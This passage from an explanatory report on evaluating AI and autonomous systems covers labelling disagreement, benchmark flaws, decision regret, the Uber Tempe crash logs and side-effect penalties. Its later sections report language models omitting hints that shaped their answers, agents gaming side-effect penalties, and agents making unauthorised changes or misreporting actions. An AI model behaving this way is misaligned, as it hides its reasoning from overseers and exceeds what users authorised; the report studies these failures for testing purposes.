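Every metric in this section compares a report with ground truth, so it can be no more accurate than the record of what was there. On a test range, that record may not exist. Suppose the vehicle reports a person behind a hedge at 14:09, where no tester can see. The report could be a false alarm or an impressive detection. To score it, the testers need to know where everyone on the range was at 14:09, for instance from satellite trackers that each person carries. They also need those positions to count the people the vehicle failed to report.

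Ground truth for images usually comes from human labellers, who might draw outlines round the target objects, as *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes. People disagree most about the difficult cases. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) measured how much dermatologists agreed when diagnosing skin images, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.456 for a control group of images and 0.275 for images that were difficult for AI models.

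Doctors can sometimes settle such disagreements with a laboratory test. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed the diagnosis for 245 of the 254 difficult images from one dataset. The dermatologists missed every case of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, among the difficult images. If their opinions had been the answer key, a model could have scored well by repeating their mistakes. No laboratory test can establish whether a man beside a road looked hostile, so a military dataset with that label may contain the same kind of error that no one can find.

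*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that testers should measure how much experts agree on each label and interpret scores accordingly. Where agreement is low, an independent expert also scores worse against the labels, so a low score there may be weak evidence about the model's ability. The paper cites research in dermatology in which ignoring the uncertainty made models look better than they were. Testers could report agreed and disputed cases separately. Dropping the disputed ones would be a mistake, because the vehicle will still encounter them on the road.

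An answer key can also be plainly wrong. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for AI agents that write software, and it marks their work with automated tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they check for details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accept incomplete solutions. Of the 731 public tasks, an AI-assisted review found 200 broken, and experienced engineers found 249. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, some of those passes came from broken tasks.

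### From a good model to a good system

*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) observes that machine-learning engineers try to maximise a model's performance on representative data, while test engineers want to know whether the finished system behaves as expected and meets its users' needs. In practice, both use the same metrics. Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no established "application-centric" metrics, which would measure whether a system can operate safely and reliably in its real surroundings.

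Traditional software has to pass every test case, but a machine-learning model needs only a high enough overall score. A vision component could therefore pass with a score of 95 per cent even if it failed on every wheelchair user in the test.

Later work has begun to connect model scores to what the system has to do. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the recall that an aircraft's vision model needs from a safety target for the aircraft. The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

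Suppose the model misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, and each miss is independent of the others. The system fails only if the model misses the sign in at least 7 of the 12 images. By the binomial formula, the chance of that is about 5 in 100,000, which is within the target. The system would still just meet the target with a miss rate of 12.4 per cent. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 90 per cent per image. This figure is derived from the system's target and the number of images, so it would change if the aircraft taxied faster or the camera took fewer images.

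The derivation's weak point is its assumption that errors on the 12 images are independent, since all 12 show the same sign in nearly the same light. If one sign in 1,000 were too faded for the model to detect, those signs alone would cause 10 failures in 10,000, five times the limit, while lowering average recall by only about 0.1 percentage points. The derivation also covers only scenes that contain a sign. A model that reported a sign in every image would have perfect recall, so the system needs a separate limit on false alarms.

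Without a link of this kind, a good score can be a poor predictor of usefulness. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this for coding agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that grades agents' patches with automated tests. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them.

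The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, which it measured by also giving them human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of those. After the same adjustment, the agents' average score was about 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged the patches than when the automated tests did.

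The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. Many of the rejected patches were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others had passed the automated tests even though they did not fix the problem, or fixed it but broke other code.

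## How can the quality of a single decision be judged?

Even if the supply vehicle's vision component finds the van and everyone near it, the vehicle still has to choose whether to wait, pull out or turn back. Testers have an answer key for images, but no such key exists for the vehicle's choices, so they need another standard. The right standard depends on the kind of decision.

### Goals, situations and next steps

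Porter and colleagues base their scheme on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 theory of problem solving. In that theory, a problem consists of possible states of the world and procedures that lead from one state to another. To solve it, a person or machine needs a goal, a description of the present state and a way to choose the next procedure. Each involves a different type of decision.

| Type of decision | What the system settles | Example from the supply vehicle | Proposed measure |
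|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Which goal to pursue, and within what limits | Reach the depot by the farm track | Progress towards the mission after the choice; expert review of the reasoning |
| Perceptual | What the situation is | The van is stationary and nobody is behind it | Agreement with ground truth |
| Procedural | What to do next | Brake, then reverse into a gateway | How well the action achieves the current goal |

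The types apply to tasks rather than to whole machines. A mine-clearing robot might choose its own path and decide which objects are mines, while a person decides whether to disarm them. Testers should therefore list the decisions the machine makes in each task before choosing metrics.

The accuracy measures in the previous section apply to perceptual decisions. Procedural decisions are usually the easiest to test, because testers can compare the result with the goal. For example, they can check whether an autopilot holds the height and speed it was given. But if the goal was wrong or the system misread the scene, a bad result isn't evidence that the procedural decisions were bad. Some systems handle a long task entirely through moment-to-moment choices, without setting intermediate goals, so testers have to run them through the whole task many times.

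Executive decisions are the hardest to judge, partly because an early choice can limit later options. The goals the system passed over may matter as much as the one it chose. Limits such as "avoid hitting pedestrians" also count as goals in this scheme. In most machine learning, the designers set the goals, so an engineer may be responsible for a bad executive decision.

### Measuring progress along the way

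The final result of a mission is a weak test of one decision, because many other events also affect it. Suppose taking the farm track instead of waiting raises the vehicle's chance of passing a halfway checkpoint on schedule from 60 to 80 per cent. Of the vehicles that pass on schedule, 90 per cent deliver on time, compared with 70 per cent of the others. The better choice therefore raises the chance of an on-time delivery only from 82 to 86 per cent.

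For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 80 runs with each choice if they recorded the checkpoint, but about 1,300 if they recorded only deliveries. Each further stage between the decision and the result would weaken the effect more. Porter and colleagues call this separation distance, which testers can express as elapsed time, the number of decisions in between or the number of options open to the system.

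They recommend recording progress with what they call intermediate outcome metrics, preferably continuous ones such as minutes gained. In their American football comparison, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. A team that wastes its first two downs on unlikely passes faces a difficult third. If the team then fails, the effect of the third-down choice is the easiest to detect because it is closest to the outcome, but the first two choices may have done more to cause the failure.

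Raw progress can also be a misleading measure. In football, an eight-yard gain is enough if the team needs seven yards but not if it needs twelve. Analysts therefore use expected points, the average net value of the next score from a given situation. For the supply vehicle, the equivalent would be the chance of an on-time delivery from its present position, which is more informative than the kilometres it has covered.

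Expected points also let analysts judge a coach's decision without looking at who won. On fourth down, a team can try for the remaining yards or kick the ball, and if the attempt fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes a near-universal consensus among researchers that professional coaches have been too cautious in this situation. Game results alone would probably not have revealed this caution, because cautious teams also win games.

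### Regret

Regret is a direct measure of how much a decision cost:

regret = value of the best available action − value of the action taken

Suppose the supply vehicle's owners value an on-time delivery at 100 points, a late one at 40 and a collision at −10,000. The vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of arriving on time if it waits behind the van and an 80 per cent chance if it takes the farm track. In both cases, it otherwise arrives late. If it pulls out at the blind bend, it has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a collision and otherwise arrives on time.

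| Action | Expected value | Regret, given what the vehicle could know | Regret in hindsight on one particular day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 18 | 0 |
| Pull out | 49.5 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Take the farm track | 88 | 0 | 60 |

Testers should judge a decision by the information available when it was made. On the day shown in the last column, the van leaves after a minute, the oncoming lane happens to be empty and a culvert collapses under the track. Scoring the decisions in hindsight would therefore rank the best one last and give the dangerous one a perfect score.

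*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) builds on hindsight regret to find cases where a robot's wrong prediction about people's movements led to a poor action. The paper shows that the raw difference in value can rank decisions wrongly across different scenes. A loss of 18 points is serious when the sensible actions lie within 20 points of one another, but trivial when they differ by thousands. The paper therefore scores each decision from zero to one, relative to the behaviour expected in that context.

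Testers also have to decide which actions count as available. If the vehicle's software did not generate the option of calling its operator, comparing its choice only with the options it did generate would miss that failure. The list should include any action the vehicle could have taken.

A more serious objection is that the best action is often unknown. The table ranks the farm track first using exact probabilities, but in practice nobody would know that the chance of a collision at that bend was 1 in 200. If it were below about 1 in 840, pulling out would have the highest expected value. The ranking would also change if the owners valued avoiding a collision at less than 2,300 points.

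Football has the same problem, despite its simple rules and detailed records. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) finds that many situations have too little data to trust a single estimate of a team's chance of winning. It therefore recalculates the estimates on many resampled versions of the historical data, and recommends a decision only when it comes out ahead with high confidence. Testers could likewise calculate regret over a range of plausible probabilities and costs, and mark a decision as bad only if its regret is high across the whole range. Some decisions would get no score, but that is better than giving them a precise score based on a guess.

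The records may also omit something the decision-maker could see. Football data gave the distance to go only approximately, while a coach on the field could tell an inch from a yard. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* cites research suggesting that earlier studies overstated coaches' caution for this reason. A tester who did not know that the vehicle's sensors had detected mud on the track could likewise overstate the vehicle's caution.

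### Asking experts

Armed forces certify people's tactical judgement without calculating regret. Porter and colleagues describe how instructors examine the way a student represents the problem and whether the reasoning is sound, and ask the student to explain any questionable decision. Instructors also assess observable actions, but these are not reliable enough alone. The student's reasons are a better guide to how he or she would handle a different situation.

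Expert review can work for machines if the reviewers can see how the machine reached its decision, but they can assume less about a machine than about a person. A driving examiner can assess a sixteen-year-old quickly because ordinary life has already tested the candidate's eyesight, coordination and desire to stay alive. Testers of a driverless vehicle have to check its equivalents of all three.

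Experts can also review decisions that a machine does not carry out. Hospitals let trainee doctors perform low-risk tasks under supervision and ask them what they would do in harder cases. Porter and colleagues suggest the same for systems that are dangerous to test. For example, an uncrewed combat aircraft approved only for reconnaissance could record which targets it would have attacked electronically. Experts would study those records before allowing it to make such attacks with a person's approval. The method cannot show what would have happened next, because the enemy never had to respond.

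But experts disagree, as the dermatologists in the previous section did. Porter and colleagues urge "extreme caution" on questions where ground truth is a matter of opinion, such as how much risk to bystanders is acceptable.

Reviewers' disagreement does less harm if testers measure it. Each reviewer can score the decision separately, without knowing how the run ended. Knowing the result can bias the verdict, as it did in the Army's inquiry into the second Patriot shootdown. If three of five reviewers would have waited and two would have taken the track, both choices are probably defensible. If all five reject pulling out, that is much stronger evidence of a bad decision. Even then, the reviewers could be wrong about an unfamiliar solution. Porter and colleagues point out that a choice no human would have made is not necessarily bad, and finding such choices is one reason to use AI.

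### Recording what the system perceived and considered

Reviewers cannot question a route planner about its decisions, so they need a record of how it made them. Tools built into the system log its sensor readings, its internal representation of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomy calls these tools "cognitive instrumentation."

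With such a log, a tester can work out whether a bad decision began in perception, reasoning or selection, the three steps that Sparrow and colleagues distinguish. The tester can also find out whether the system's world model was accurate but incomplete. For example, a vehicle that brakes badly on ice may correctly record everything it tracks but not track the road temperature. Better algorithms would not solve this if the vehicle has no thermometer.

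One early tool tested the control software of an uncrewed ship designed to follow submarines. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *AVIA Provides Test, Evaluation for Autonomy Systems* (2016) describes how the tool fed the software simulated traffic and read data from several "tap points" inside the software. Engineers could tell whether a problem began in the sensors, the perception or the choice of manoeuvre. The tool could run a thousand one-hour scenarios in less than a day and show testers only the runs with unusual results.

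Human observers' notes cannot replace system logs, because two scenes that look identical to a person may differ in thousands of input values, and the system may respond differently to each. Porter and colleagues therefore want systems to record at least their inputs and outputs, and preferably the steps in between. In a large neural network, it may be unclear which internal values mean anything. Logging works better if designers divide the system into modules that pass intelligible results to one another, such as "stationary van, 20 metres ahead".

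The obstacles to instrumenting a system's decision-making are partly commercial. Porter and colleagues report that developers' proprietary claims had already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to testers. The Department of Defense's guidebook also lists the cost of building the instrumentation and the volume of data, and warns that logs may not make AI components understandable. It acknowledges that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking.

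### The Tempe crash, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used internal logs to reconstruct the decisions of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, which settled most of the questions about the car. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

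| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
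| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors reported no failures, and the system tracked the woman until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. A metric that measured only object detection would have recorded a success 5.6 seconds before impact.

Two design choices turned the changing labels into wrong predictions. First, whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Second, the software assigned each object a likely goal based on its type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, treated an unknown object as stationary, and did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

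The car was about 107 metres away when it first detected her. At 44 miles (71 kilometres) per hour, it could have stopped in roughly 41 metres, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly to brake. With a correct prediction, it could have started braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

The software planned to steer round the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, steering round her was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to act. It did not alert the operator during that second.

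When the second ended, the software still could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, which was lower than the car's physical capacity. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles (63 kilometres) per hour.

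The log confirms a combination of the explanations that Sparrow and colleagues listed in 2018. The software misidentified the woman, predicted her path wrongly and then relied on a person to respond. In Porter and colleagues' terms, the failure began with perceptual decisions, and the rule against braking to soften a crash was an executive decision that the engineers had made in advance. The software's choice to drive on was consistent with the path it had predicted, so fixing only the procedure that made this choice would not have removed the cause of the failure.

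Uber later changed each of these features. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

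Uber had also disabled the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles (16 kilometres) per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research centre tested the same model of car on a closed course, it either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly. Replays like these estimate regret by comparing the action taken with other possible actions.

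Uber's previous results had given little warning. Its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Since September 2016, the company had recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Uber knew about the hazard, because it trained its operators to watch for people crossing the road outside crosswalks. A decision metric could have exposed the software's weakness earlier, such as a count of how often it discarded the history of a moving object near the car's path.

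Better software decisions were only part of what was needed. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Investigators could follow the Uber software's decisions because it stored labels and predicted paths separately. Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, combine these steps in one large network that generates a short explanation of the scene and then a trajectory. A reviewer could read the explanation, but other factors may have determined the trajectory.

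Testers can check whether a system's explanation influences its planned trajectory by changing or deleting the explanation and seeing whether the trajectory changes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on examples that paired a plan with written reasoning. Removing the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route caused large drops. They propose that the written reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

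*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports similar results. Deleting the reasoning left planning largely intact or slightly improved it, and reducing the text to nonsense had only a moderate effect. In 8 of the 10 models evaluated, the mismatch between reasoning and action arose when the model generated the action, not in the reasoning itself. The stated action was often the better one, and calculating a trajectory directly from it with a simple model of the car's motion typically improved the plan. A system built this way would carry out the action it stated, so testers could judge its explanation by the quality of the driving.

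The reasoning text can also affect the trajectory without describing what is in the image. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore uses two tests. The first changes the text while holding the other inputs fixed. The second removes an object cited in the reasoning from the image, then has the model generate a new explanation and trajectory. If the original explanation for braking was a cyclist, removing the cyclist should change both.

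A related weakness of language models is that they do not always report what influenced their answers. Researchers test for this by planting a hint at the answer in the question and checking whether the model reports using it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which models disclosed some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. The result also depends on which text the tester reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned hints in 93.0 per cent of its working notes but in none of its final answers. Testers should therefore keep the working notes, because the final answer may omit what influenced it.

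*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention the hint in a final check even though it had no influence on the reasoning. Searching the text for the hint can therefore misjudge faithfulness in both cases. The driving experiments avoid this problem because they measure the effect on the trajectory.

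*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to improve a driving model's explanations through its training data. A rule-based planner produces each training trajectory and logs the constraints, candidate plans, safety checks and scores behind it. Software turns this log into the written reasoning that the model learns from, so the training data contains the planner's real reasons. The model could still learn to imitate the text and the trajectory separately, so testers would need to repeat the deletion test on it before relying on its explanations.

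## How can harm that the mission score ignores be counted?

Judging one decision well takes a detailed log and careful reviewers. To compare two versions of the supply vehicle over hundreds of runs, testers need a quicker method, which consists of a list of harms, a way to recognise each one in the records, and a rule for combining the counts with the mission score. Testers write the list first, because a harm missing from it will not be counted.

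### Drawing up the list

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards by studying who or what controls a system, and how. It looks for accidents that could happen even if every component worked as designed, as well as for broken parts. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomy describes four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that matter to anyone with a stake in the system, the hazards that could cause them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. For the supply vehicle, one loss is an injury to a villager, the hazard is driving too close to people, and the constraint is a minimum distance.
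2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what carries them out, and what information comes back. The operator directs the route planner, the planner directs the steering and brakes, and the cameras report on the road.
3. They go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that could create a hazard.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action might come about. The planner might fail to brake because the van hid a child from the cameras, or because the software left the response to the operator.

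The method sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds. The table applies them to a single command, braking.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | A child steps out from behind the van and the vehicle does not brake |
| The controller gives the command when it is harmful | The vehicle brakes hard for a plastic bag with a motorcyclist close behind |
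| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vehicle brakes for the child when it is already too close to stop |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The vehicle stays stopped across the exit of the ambulance station |

Testers can turn each row into a metric, such as the number of times the vehicle blocks a marked exit for more than 30 seconds. The last row is the harm nobody thought to list when the testers first scored the vehicle. The analysis would have prompted them to ask where a long stop could do damage, but to identify this harm they would still have needed someone who knew about the ambulance station.

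The guidebook summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team of experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had completed the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but had not begun its flight tests. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. For example, the protection meant to keep the aircraft within safe flying limits was inadequate, and some procedures for passing control between the software and a human were ambiguous. The manoeuvre for handing control back to a human in an emergency might also have been unsafe.

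This is good evidence that the mandatory reviews had missed problems. It does not show how many accidents the changes prevented, or whether the same experts would have found as many problems with another method. The guidebook warns that results vary widely with the analysts' skill. STPA also doesn't estimate the probability or severity of hazards, so testers still have to measure how often each one occurs and decide how much it matters.

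Another way to build a list is to collect concerns that people have already raised. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, did this for the US Navy at CNA, a federally funded research centre. They read almost 200 documents on subjects including military targeting doctrine, campaigns against autonomous weapons, driverless cars and facial recognition. They extracted 4,641 concerns and reduced them to 565 by removing duplicates and anything outside the study's scope. They wrote each one as a question and sorted the questions into 13 groups, such as command and control, protected people and objects, and the adequacy of testing. Buyers can rewrite a question as a contract requirement, and commanders can use the questions as a checklist before a mission.

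Stumborg and colleagues did not rank the questions, because each question's importance depends on the mission. They also did not treat frequency in the literature as a guide to importance. Only two of the documents mentioned whether a system can recognise an act of surrender, although this clearly matters in many situations.

Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, which limits their use as metrics. A system that recognises surrender 60% of the time and one that does so 99% of the time might both get a "yes". The team also deleted every concern that was not measurable, testable or otherwise actionable. That keeps the checklist practical, but it removes harms for which testers have no metric yet. A programme that uses the checklist should keep a second list of those harms for people to review.

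### Three scoring rules

Once the testers have a list of harms, they can check their 100 runs against it. The original software delivered on 96 runs and did harm on 9 of those, while the update delivered on 98 and did harm on 15 of those. Suppose the testers also check the failed runs and find harm on one run with the original software and none with the update.

| Scoring rule | Original software | Updated software |
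|---|---|---|
| Mission success | 96% | 98% |
| Violation rate (share of all runs with any listed harm) | 10% | 15% |
| Weighted sum, if a harmful run cancels 0.2 deliveries | 94 | 95 |
| Weighted sum, if a harmful run cancels 5 deliveries | 46 | 23 |
| Success counted only if no rule was broken | 87% | 83% |

A separate violation rate is the easiest of these to interpret, and it includes harm on failed runs. But a vehicle that never left the depot would have no violations, so the rate is useful only alongside the mission score. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that run errands for consumers, and recommends measuring usefulness and safety on the same runs.

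A weighted sum combines the two:

score = deliveries − (weight × harmful runs)

The choice of software depends on the weight. The update scores higher if a harmful run cancels less than 0.4 of a delivery, and lower if it cancels more. A weighted sum also lets a system make up for harm by completing more deliveries. At a weight of 5, a vehicle that made 100 deliveries and forced a cyclist off the road on 10 of them would score 50 and beat a vehicle that made 49 deliveries and harmed nobody. Testers can give serious harms larger weights, but someone has to decide how many deliveries a broken leg should cancel.

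Counting success only if no rule was broken prevents that exchange. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, a set of tests for agents that use websites, call this score completion under policy:

completion under policy = tasks completed without breaking any rule / all tasks

The drawback is that every violation counts the same. A scuffed kerb and an injured cyclist both turn a success into a failure. A vehicle that pulls over and calls its operator because it cannot deliver safely scores zero for that run, as does one that drives through a crowd. Tuning the vehicle on this score alone would therefore not reward it for stopping when it cannot deliver safely.

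The score also falls as the list of rules grows. Suppose a vehicle obeys each rule on 98 per cent of runs and violations are independent. It would obey every rule on about 90 per cent of runs if there were 5 rules, but on only about 36 per cent if there were 50. Completion under policy is therefore comparable only between systems scored against the same list.

As with the Patriot shootdowns, a violation rate depends on its denominator. If the vehicle forces a cyclist off the road on 3 runs in 100 but meets cyclists on only 12, the rate is 3 per cent per run but 25 per cent per encounter. Levy and colleagues partly adjust for this with a risk ratio, which divides the number of violations in a category by the number of rules in that category. But a rule can apply to a task even if the situation it covers never arises, so counting encounters is better where the logs record them.

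Testers must also decide whether to count attempted violations. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), which tests agents on organising knowledge, counts a violation only if the forbidden change takes effect, and logs requests that the system refuses without counting them. This is a reasonable way to measure damage but too lenient as a measure of decisions, because the next system the agent works with may not refuse. The near misses of the Patriot missile system in 1991 were similar warnings of harm that could follow.

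For the original software, testers should report each rule's violation rate beside the 96 and the 87. A weighted sum can help buyers choose between vehicles once they have set the weights, but it should not replace the counts used to calculate it.

### Measuring change without a list

Researchers in machine learning have tried to measure side effects without listing them. The idea is to compare the world as the agent leaves it with a baseline, usually what would have happened without the agent, and to treat the difference as a cost. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as:

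total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

β sets how heavily side effects count. An agent making an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, because breaking it would save only a moment. Researchers designed these penalties for training, but testers with a simulator could also calculate the deviation after a run.

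A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still restore the baseline. This is insensitive to the amount of damage, since the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how far the agent's actions have reduced its access to every possible state of the world:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states of max(R₀ − R₁, 0)

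R₀ is how easily the agent could reach a given state from the baseline, and R₁ is how easily it can reach that state now. Suppose the only things that can change in a village are two garden walls, each either standing or fallen, which makes four possible states. The supply vehicle can knock a wall down but cannot rebuild it. With both walls standing, it can reach all four states. If it knocks down one wall, it can no longer reach the two states in which that wall is standing, so the penalty is 2/4. If it knocks down both, it loses three states and the penalty is 3/4. The simple measure would give a penalty of 1 in both cases, so a vehicle that had knocked down one wall would get no further penalty for knocking down the other.

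*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) bases its penalty on goals instead of states. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. These goals don't have to describe what the designers care about. In small simulated worlds, agents avoided side effects even when the researchers generated the goals at random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulations. A plausible reason is that a broken object or a blocked path interferes with many goals at once.

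All these measures depend on the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show that a poor choice can encourage new kinds of harm. The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start. In one of their simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the agent can no longer restore the starting state, so it reduces its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the diner gets it. A supply vehicle with this baseline might similarly try to stop the delivery van from leaving the village.

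A different baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the diner, who would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a belt and break. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for leaving it intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. A supply vehicle with this baseline could deliver the medical stores and then take them away to reduce its penalty.

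Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. It avoids both problems, but it can miss delayed effects. If the vehicle leaves the farmer's gate open, only the gate has changed a second later, and the cattle may not escape for an hour. To catch such effects, the measure has to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the results.

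Doing nothing is also an awkward baseline for a vehicle. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Switching off a lorry on a blind bend is dangerous, so a reckless manoeuvre could look harmless by comparison.

*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the attainable-utility penalty tracks the agent's own ability to achieve goals, although other people's options may matter more. While the supply vehicle blocks the ambulance station, it keeps almost all of its own options because it can drive away at any time, but the ambulance crew loses the chance to reach a patient in time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that the original method offers no principled way to choose the size of the penalty and no guarantee about how often an agent will break a rule.

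Testers could use these measures to choose which logs to read, but not yet to decide whether a system passes. A run that permanently changed many things deserves a closer look even if it broke no listed rule.

### How often does success hide a violation?

The largest experiments on this question use software agents, because testers can run them thousands of times and record every change they make. Levy and colleagues attached 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in applications for managing code, online shops and customer records. Some rules required the agent to ask the user before deleting a record, and others prohibited it from inventing missing data.

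Three agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 24.3 per cent of the tasks, but only 15.0 per cent without breaking a rule. About 38 per cent of the tasks they completed therefore involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2 per cent on tasks with one rule to 7.1 per cent on tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate barely changed. Some of that fall is to be expected, because more rules give an agent more chances to break one. One agent, WebVoyager, had a small gap between its two scores, 12.8 and 10.3 per cent. Levy and colleagues attribute this to WebVoyager rarely getting far enough into a task for the rules to apply.

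Newer models complete many more tasks, but estimates of how often those completed tasks involve violations vary widely. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. For each completed task, they checked whether the agent followed company policy, reported policy and data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Depending on the model and setting, 27 to 78 per cent of completed tasks failed at least one of these checks.

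The stricter rule also changed the ranking. In the shop, Mistral completed 68 per cent of tasks and Kimi 61 per cent, but under the stricter rule Mistral scored 16 per cent and Kimi 27 per cent. An AI model did the judging. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 of the airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with about 94 to 95 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a much lower figure. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it lists the changes the user has authorised and counts any other change as a violation, apart from minor bookkeeping. The models reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, but made an unauthorised change in 12.8 per cent of those successful runs. Many of these violations came from deliberately ambiguous requests, such as an instruction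 to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The agent should have asked which one the user meant. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

Two models with nearly the same success rate differed greatly in how often they made unauthorised changes, so a buyer who looked only at success would have had almost no reason to prefer the safer one. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal on 87.6 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 on 88.1 per cent, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes on 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 on 7.5 per cent.

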